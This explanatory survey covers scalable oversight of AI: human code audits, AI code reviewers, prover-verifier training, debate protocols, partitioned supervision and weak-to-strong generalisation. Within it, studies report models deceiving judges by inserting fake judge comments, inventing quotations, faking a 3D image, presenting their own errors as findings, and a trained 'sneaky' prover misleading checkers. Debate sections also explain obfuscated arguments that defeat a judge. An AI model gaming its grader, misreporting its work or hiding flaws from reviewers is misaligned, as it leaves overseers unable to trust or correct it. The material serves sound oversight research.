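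Contributors might study their own code just before the meeting. The short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and the auditors may also look for records from the time of the work. Companies might use the audits to blame individual engineers for a pace of work that management set, so Bodkin and colleagues want responsibility to be collective and would bar companies from using the results in performance reviews. A harder problem is that auditors may need money or access from the companies they audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory external audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor, along with outside oversight of the auditors.

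Bodkin and colleagues outline a first pilot of 22 audits over three months at a leading AI company, which would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or about 45 per audit, and 150 hours of the company's staff time. If the auditors found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood everything or the audits were too weak to reveal what they didn't understand.

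## Using AI reviewers to help human reviewers

An AI reviewer lists possible faults in a piece of output, and a person decides which are real. This can save work because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. An engineer might reread a 600-line code change and still not notice that it charges some customers twice, but could confirm the fault in minutes if a comment pointed to the right line.

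### How developers train an AI reviewer

In an early version of the idea, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write critiques of summaries and trained language models to imitate them. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries than people working alone. The increase was similar for flaws that a person had put there to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault. But when the models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether a summary was flawed, the results suggested that they detected some flaws their critiques never named. Larger models did not clearly close this gap.

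McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, went beyond imitation. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code that ChatGPT had written:

1. A contractor puts a subtle fault into the code and describes it as if reporting it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing AI reviewer misses the fault in at least one of three attempts.
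3. The contractor rates several critiques of the altered code, partly on whether they name the planted fault.
4. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts CriticGPT to write critiques that score highly.

One contractor altered a function that was supposed to create several separate lists. The new version created a single list under several names, so a change made under one name would appear under all of them. Knowing about the fault made the critiques easier to rate. When no fault had been planted, raters agreed less often. Reviewers trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

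On code with natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors in 63 per cent of cases. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted errors than the contractors, although they typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The contractors tended to write short reviews, and some did not know the libraries the code used.

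McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. In 24 per cent of the cases where it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Other people who re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique marked down only 6 per cent as severely. The 24 per cent figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so the comparison mainly shows that it could pick out answers worth checking again.

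### More faults found, more false alarms

CriticGPT caught more faults when it made more claims, but more of those claims were then trivial or wrong. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues had it write 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

*R* + *λ* × *k*

where *R* is the rating that the second model predicts, *k* is the number of passages criticised and *λ* is a setting. Suppose one critique has two comments and a predicted rating of 2.0, and another has five comments and a rating of 1.4. With *λ* = 0.1 the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With *λ* = 0.3 the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6.

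In another part of the experiment, contractors received CriticGPT's comments before writing their own reviews. These teams caught about as many faults as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. In Anthropic's permission test, people also added little to what the classifier caught, blocking only six dangerous commands that it had allowed. But CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and is now an old model, so its results are weak evidence of how much people add to a current AI reviewer.

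### OpenAI's code reviewer

By late 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every change to OpenAI's internal code. Unlike the earlier CriticGPT, which saw only a question and a short answer, this reviewer can open any file in the project and run the code. This matters because a change can look correct by itself and still break something elsewhere. For example, if a programmer renames a setting in one file, an unchanged file may still use the old name.

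Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole project and could run code than when it saw only the change. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. Its instructions can range from reporting everything it finds to reporting only the most certain and serious faults. OpenAI chose a setting near the latter to keep false alarms rare.

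OpenAI's engineers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the AI reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, since an engineer may dismiss a correct comment. Trębacz and colleagues hired experienced engineers to grade comments, but the graders found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Trębacz also describes dismissing comments on familiar code and discovering only after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right. The figure also doesn't measure missed faults. The team has seen fewer accepted changes that later needed a repair, which is better evidence about missed faults, but it published no numbers.

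### Measurements from 2026

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured misses directly, using 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the whole project and write and run their own tests.

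| Model | Miss rate at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | False alarm rate | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6–9% | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6–20% | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45 per cent of the wrong changes. In the larger collection that the sample came from, about one in six Django changes that passed the ordinary tests was wrong. At that rate, the share of correct changes rises from 83 per cent before any review to 91 per cent among those that Opus accepts at medium effort. Raising Opus's effort from low to medium cost an extra 41 cents for each additional wrong change it caught, but raising it from medium to high cost $2.30.

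These miss rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday faults, because the ordinary tests had already removed the obvious ones. Some of the misses may have been reasonable decisions. A model compared the stricter tests with the original requests and classified 32 of the 55 wrong changes as cases where the test checked something the request did not call for. Without those 32, the sample is too small to show that more effort helps. Two of the three researchers work on a tool that uses AI reviewers, although the results do not make such tools look good.

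*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub. Developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the code suggestions made by AI agents, a significantly smaller share than of those made by people. Adopted AI suggestions increased the length and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did. More than 95 per cent of the agents' comments were about defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also discussed testing, asked questions to understand the change and shared knowledge, so replacing them with AI reviewers may leave this work undone.

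AI review also has an uncertain effect on workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 people at a large software company and 2,590 survey responses. Respondents who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of changes than those who didn't. People with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try it, so the survey can't rule out that it helped. But the result doesn't support the hope that AI review alone will clear the backlog.

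AI reviewers may be most clearly useful for checking material that nobody would otherwise have checked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the AI reviewers had read the papers' analysis code, and one reported a fault that, if real, would have made a paper's core data wrong. One scientist said a human reviewer would not have opened that code. Such reports still took work to confirm. One scientist used an AI coding agent to check a claim, and another thought a claim was right but could not be certain without reading the rest of the code.

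### When people read only what the AI flags

In the earlier illustrative example, 50 of 1,000 code changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer finds 80 per cent of the faults and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound changes. It therefore raises 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, and misses 10 faults. We also assume that a person notices 60 per cent of faults when reading without help, confirms 90 per cent of the faults the AI has pointed out, and spends ten minutes on each change.

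| Arrangement | Changes people read | Hours | Faults caught | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything, with no AI | 1,000 | 167 | 30 | 20 |
| People read only what the AI flags | 135 | 23 | 36 | 14 |
| People read everything, with the AI's comments | 1,000 | 167 | 42 | 8 |

On these figures, reading only the flagged changes catches more faults than reading everything without AI, and takes about a seventh of the time. Compared with reading everything with the AI's comments, it takes 144 fewer hours but misses six more faults.

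The arrangement depends heavily on the AI reviewer's miss rate, which nobody can see once people stop reading the other 865 changes. If the miss rate were 47 per cent, as it was for Opus at medium effort in Shen and colleagues' experiment, people would catch only about 24 faults, fewer than without AI. The only visible difference would be about 14 fewer warnings. Checking a small sample of unflagged changes would not quickly reveal the problem, because 100 of them would contain only two or three faults.

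False alarms can do similar damage. Since most of the alarms in the example are false, people may start to dismiss them without much thought. If they confirmed only 60 per cent of the true alarms instead of 90, they would again catch 24 faults.

The last row of the table may be optimistic because it assumes that people read unflagged changes as carefully as they did before they had an AI reviewer. Because of automation bias, they may treat the absence of a flag as approval, and Trębacz and colleagues report that some of OpenAI's engineers already rely on the reviewer in this way. If people noticed only 20 per cent of the ten remaining faults, they would find two rather than six.

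Many teams concentrate on checking the warnings from AI reviewers. Kerner (2026), *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*, reports on a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Seventy-four per cent of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch problems the tool missed. Most respondents also said that developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand, though 58 per cent said they understand the code's intent but not every detail.

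CodeRabbit itself releases most of its low-risk changes without human review. It counts the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who releases risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review their changes until their record improves. This gives the company some information about missed defects, but only after they have reached its product.

An AI reviewer could also mark each part of a change with its risk and the model's confidence, rather than simply flagging it or not. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes such marks, based on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43. AI-written code doesn't show which parts are uncertain, which a human colleague could tell the reviewer. The marks would help only if the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

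### When the same model writes and reviews

In the LeadDev survey, 47 per cent of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Two checks help most when they miss different faults. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of 50 faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss only

50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2

If the two reviewers always miss the same faults, both will miss 10, and the second review adds nothing. A model that reviews its own code is likely to be closer to this case. If it misread the instructions while writing, it may misread them the same way while reviewing.

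Asking the same reviewer again may not help much either. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, and none of the verdicts changed. Their three models also reviewed three further changes at every effort setting, and accepted the two wrong ones in all 18 reviews of them. The three models come from one company and may have learned from similar data.

Models from different companies can share blind spots too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted faults that only someone who knew the rules of a particular field would recognise. One program applied a single tax rate to all income instead of a different rate to each bracket. Another scheduled maintenance only when an aircraft had reached its limits for both flying hours and flights, instead of either one. The share of faults that AI reviewers found ranged from none to all, depending on the fault and the model.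 One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points, but in all five reviews, the AI criticised the order of the data and called the method correct. A panel of four models from three families showed the same pattern. Adding a second model won't catch a fault if neither model applies the relevant rule, so writing the rule down for the reviewer may help more.

An AI reviewer also shares the practical limits of the AI that did the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a faked 3D image that GPT-5.5 produced for a design job. A reviewer has to open the project and inspect its shapes to detect the fake. A model that can't reliably operate the design software won't do that, whether it is doing the job or grading it.

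Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own work too highly, is a separate problem. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found this bias in models judging open-ended answers. An AI reviewer with the same bias might accept code from its own model that it would reject from a person.

In Epoch's earlier round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra made an error that self-review might easily miss. It ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer that also attributed the failures to the models would find the write-up consistent with the data.

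At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to write code that gets past its own review. The reviewer comments on 36 per cent of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46 per cent lead to a change in the code, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written changes. They conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code. But if the model misses a fault both when writing and when reviewing, it makes no comment, so the fault doesn't lower the share of comments that lead to changes. Looking at later repairs, or having people and unrelated models review the code, would be a better way to find such faults.

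### Output that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train the writing model to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They found that training a model only to reach correct answers could make its written solutions harder for people to check.

One method trains two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions and is rewarded when the verifier accepts them, provided they are correct in its "helpful" role or wrong in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the wrong ones it had accepted, before the next round begins. The method includes the sneaky role because a verifier trained only on the helpful prover's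 mistakes might accept any solution that looked tidy.

Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only the small verifier. However, they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone.

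Ordinary AI-written code may also be hard for a weak checker to follow. As OpenAI's reviewer was given less computation, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Difficulty following the AI-written code would explain this, but the faults in that code may also have been subtler.

Formal proofs are the extreme case of this approach, because even a very simple program can check them without accepting a wrong argument. Ordinary explanations offer no such guarantee. Kirchner and colleagues could train their verifier only because every problem had a known answer. Nobody knows the right answer when forecasting the effects of raising the pension age, so a verifier trained on people's opinions of such forecasts might learn to reward whatever sounds convincing.

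## Judging answers that no reviewer can check directly

For answers such as the pension forecast, researchers have proposed several procedures that change what people have to judge. Each depends on an assumption that may not hold.

| Procedure | What people do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | Judge or combine small parts | Sound parts add up to a sound whole |
| Debate | Decide which of two AI systems argued better | A true answer is easier to defend than a false one |
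| Partitioned supervision | Say whether one option from their own field is wrong | Each expert gets an option at random and rules out only wrong ones |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Label examples as well as they can | The stronger model learns the intended task rather than the labellers' mistakes |

### Splitting a task into parts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Iterated amplification turns this idea into a training method. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a loop with roughly these steps:

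1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines the results into an answer to the hard question.
4. Developers train a new model to give that answer directly, and the loop starts again with harder questions.

Suppose the person can add only two numbers at a time, and the first model has learned to do the same. To add four numbers, the person gives two to each of two copies of the model and adds the results. Developers then train the next model on these totals. Each round doubles how many numbers the model can add, so the tenth model can add 1,024, even though the person still adds only two at a time. The last model is expected to behave as intended because all its abilities come from steps that a person supervised.

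Small errors can build up. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. If each goes wrong one time in 1,000, the whole calculation is free of mistakes only about 36 per cent of the time.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and others proposed in 2018, splits up the evaluation instead. For the pension forecast, people might first train one helper to check whether the cited statistics support each claim, and another to look for missing causes. Both jobs are easier to judge than the forecast. People would then rate whole forecasts with the helpers' assistance, and developers would train the forecasting model on those ratings. The method works only if each helper's job is easier to evaluate than the job it helps with.

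In step-by-step supervision, people rate each step of a model's reasoning as well as its result. For example, a model might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, so rating only the result would reward a method that fails for almost every other fraction. People who rate the steps would reject it.

All of these methods need reasoning that people can break into steps and check. In *Debate update*, a 2020 research report, Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably confident without being able to write down such an argument. That confidence may come from long experience with similar cases, and a layperson could not verify each part of that experience.

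### The rules of a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a procedure in which two AI systems see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks one winner, the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train a model by having copies of it debate each other and rewarding the winner. After training, people can use the model's opening answer without holding a debate, because training should have favoured answers that survive one.

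In one example of a debate, Alice and Bob argue about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objections until they reach a statement that the judge can settle, without listing every argument for or against the two places.

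Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think this claim should be tested in each setting.

A long sum shows how a debate can narrow a large claim to a small one. Suppose that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, but Alice claims 50,007. The rules require Alice to give the sum of each half, and she states 24,600 and 25,407. These add up to her total, so the judge finds nothing wrong yet. Since the total is wrong, though, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks the second half, which really adds up to 25,400, and Alice has to split it again. The quantity of numbers in dispute shrinks like this:

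1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten rounds, Alice claims that one particular number is 58. The judge looks it up and finds 51, so Bob wins. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given correct sums in every round, and the last number would have matched. A list of about a million numbers would take only twenty rounds.

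*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge can read this little for a very wide range of problems. In one version, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob names a step that is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, Alice's result for it and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* elementary yes-or-no operations, this is at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million operations.

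### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues also worked out which questions a debate could answer in theory. A method takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*². If the number grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does, it soon becomes too large to be practical. For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

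They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure *H* that returns yes or no for a question *q*. The more turns the debaters get, the harder the questions that the same kind of judge can settle:

| Arrangement | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | *H*(*q*) | P |
| Alice offers evidence *x* | ∃*x*: *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Bob may reply with *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
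| The number of turns may grow polynomially with *n* | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ …: *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

The third formula means that Alice has a statement *x* that wins whatever Bob replies. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. In optimal play, both debaters always make the best statement available. According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play leads to the right answer. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE question can be written in the form in the last row, and that form describes a debate.

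For example, Alice might claim to know how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰⁰. That range contains more numbers than the observable universe contains atoms, but halving it 300 times leaves a single number for the judge to test. However, Alice must know the right count for each half, and Bob must know which of Alice's counts is false. The theorem allows for this by putting no limit on their computing power, and it also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

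### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob can tell which half of the sum is wrong by adding it up. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, many about physics, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored, can be used to show how a false claim could win a debate. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that it has none. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range is empty. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to do much of the work of factoring the number to find out which. If he guesses, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this until they reach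 a single number. That number is almost certainly not a factor, so Alice wins.

Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might recognise this trick, since proving that the quick test works is visibly easier than factoring. They had no such remedy for the physics questions, where a dishonest debater can repeatedly choose a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough of these choices, the debater either is defending something true or has collected several false claims that make the wrong answer easy to support.

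One debater says a long argument is sound, and the other says it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge hears these same claims in honest and dishonest cases. Spot checks hardly help when only a few of many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust such arguments only if they were short enough to search or would remain correct despite a few flaws. They expected the same limit to apply to iterated amplification.

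### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her complete argument in steps that people could check. Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Alice's trick with RSA-2048 fails because she would have to go through every possible factor. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the amount of human judgement needed does not grow with the length of the argument.

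One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study alone. Alice wins if the share of raters who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

The guarantee applies only if the full argument is short enough to write down, the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and the conclusion is not too sensitive to individual judgements. The number *K* measures this sensitivity. If *K* = 1, shifting the probabilities of the individual judgements by one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by less than one point. The judge's work grows with *K*². For *K* = 1, the protocol as written needs roughly 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. Figures in proofs of this kind are usually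 far larger than necessary, but this one is far from practical.

### Putting probabilities on the claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* still splits a claim repeatedly, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice divides the question into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The next round is about that claim, and a person judges the last round. Alice scores points only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she scores more when the error is larger.

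Suppose one of Alice's ten claims about RSA-2048 is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can reject Alice's conclusion without finding the flaw by saying that exactly one claim is false and giving each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice does the same in the next round, his estimate is off by at most about one point, so she gains very little from either round.

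Bob could use the same method against a sound argument by casting slight doubt on many of its parts. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, when each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be true has ρ = 100, so 1 per cent doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

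The protocol rejects some true answers because the only arguments for them are unstable. An honest Bob can still win on average against wrong answers, without much more computation than Alice uses. The bound on Bob's extra work contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is useful only when each split has a few parts. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

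Nobody has shown that the most important questions have stable arguments. A pension forecast might have one if it is based on many independent studies, but not if it depends on a single assumption about migration.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about long texts, which they could quote but the judge could not read in full. Judges reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

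*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes studies from 2024 that seemed to disagree about how much debate helps. Khan and others found that debate helped when the judge couldn't see the passage being debated. Kenton and others gave weak AI judges the full problem, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and found smaller gains. A debater can supply missing information by quoting the decisive sentence from a hidden passage, but a judge who has the whole problem and can't solve it needs help with the reasoning. In consultancy, some of these studies also required the adviser to defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes the method look worse than it would if advisers could choose their own answers.

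Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. A stronger model solved a problem, and a weaker judge saw the problem and the solution. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed. The same model played solver and critic, and neither role required it to defend a position it considered false. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles. The last column of the table gives the change in the judge's score, which averages how well it recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones.

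| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain over a single adviser (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

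Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without testing them. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these explanations from the general strength of the models. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the gain came from a single independent critique.

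*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied people as judges. The 507 participants answered questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether "mirror life" raises safety concerns. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, with one copy defending the true statement and another defending the false one.

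| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People voting in groups, weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9%, not significant |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Participants showed a statistically significant improvement after a debate and none with a single adviser, but the debate group started lower. The percentages correspond to about 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, too few to be sure that their final scores differ. Participants mostly lacked knowledge of the topics, so the debates may have helped by giving them facts rather than by improving their reasoning. Letting groups discuss the debate before deciding worked no better than a simple vote.

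### Training a model with debate

Debate was originally meant to provide a training signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this use with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that solved mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver, Alice, was rewarded with the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, Bob, who received the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training.

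Without a critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge. It inserted comments into its solutions that seemed to come from the judge, and by 60 per cent of the way through training almost every solution contained some. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. This did not happen with a critic, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak, which may matter more than the two extra points because developers wouldn't be able to tell when to stop training on a task without known answers.

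The debates needed strict rules. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by allowing it no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

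Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge. Both studies used mathematics, where a false objection is easier to expose than in a forecast.

### Whether the truth is easier to defend

In the study by Carro and colleagues, participants chose between a true statement and a false one, each defended by an equally capable debater. The share of correct verdicts is therefore also the share of debates that the truthful side won. That share was 57.6 per cent in a group of about 92 people, which is not clearly above half. With weighted votes it was 65.3 per cent, which is better evidence that the truth has a modest advantage. The debaters had no training in debate, and training might have helped either side.

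A model that can identify the correct answer may still struggle to convince a judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the right verdict. Bob improved only slowly, although the same model learned well when it had to classify the solutions itself. The researchers suspect the judge's verdicts responded too little or too inconsistently to Bob's arguments to provide a useful signal.

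Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8 per cent of the time and a wrong one 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels that combined different models, they gave up a correct answer 18.7 per cent of the time and a wrong one 25.8 per cent of the time. The researchers had assigned the judges' initial beliefs through prompts, and some judges may have held the false ones more firmly. Still, the same arguments can move one panel towards the truth and another away from it, so anyone who relies on debate has to test the judge as well as the debaters.

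### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions need more fields of knowledge than any one expert has. A heart specialist may be unable to identify a patient's disease but certain that it is not a heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgements to measure how often an AI system is right on multiple-choice questions:

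1. For each question, choose one of the *K* options at random.
2. Ask the specialist for that option whether it is the answer.
3. If the specialist says yes, record the option as correct. If not, record it as ruled out.
4. Among the questions with a ruled-out option, count how often the AI system chose something else.

A right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer hits it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because it is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong options. If *A* is the system's accuracy, the share *q* of answers that avoid the ruled-out option is therefore

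*q* = 1 − (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1)

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If each question has four options and a system avoids the ruled-out option 90 per cent of the time, it is right on 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70 per cent of the questions. This calculation does not require knowing which of its answers are right.

Ruling out an option gives less information than identifying the correct answer, so the method needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many labels to reach the same precision, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. At an accuracy of 70 per cent, this is almost four times as many labels for four options and about 27 times for 20.

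The formula also fails if experts are not chosen at random. A hospital would normally send a heart specialist the cases that look like heart disease. The options the specialist rules out would then be the tempting ones, which the AI system also tends to choose when it is wrong, so the estimate would be too low. Specialists who rule out the correct option would also distort the estimate.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, which improved their performance. The method can therefore help with training as well as measurement. However, a reviewer cannot use it to decide whether to accept a particular answer, and it needs a fixed list of options, so it does not work for open-ended forecasts.

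### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the supervisor's judgement as it is and relies on the stronger model to improve on it. Burns and others tested this in 2023 by having a small model stand in for human supervisors:

1. The weaker model labels a set of examples and makes some mistakes.
2. Developers train the stronger model on those labels.
3. They compare both models with the correct answers, which they kept out of training.

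According to Dung and Mai, the stronger model often did better than its supervisor, though not on every task. It had already learned a lot before this training, so the labels may only have had to show it which task to perform. The gain was larger when the training method encouraged the stronger model to rely on its own predictions, and when developers trained a series of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one.

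What the stronger model learns depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. It may learn the correct rule despite random mistakes, because they follow no pattern. But it can also learn a consistent mistake, such as a preference for confident answers. Training the model to rely on its own judgments could also reinforce any errors it already makes, and nobody could detect this without known answers.

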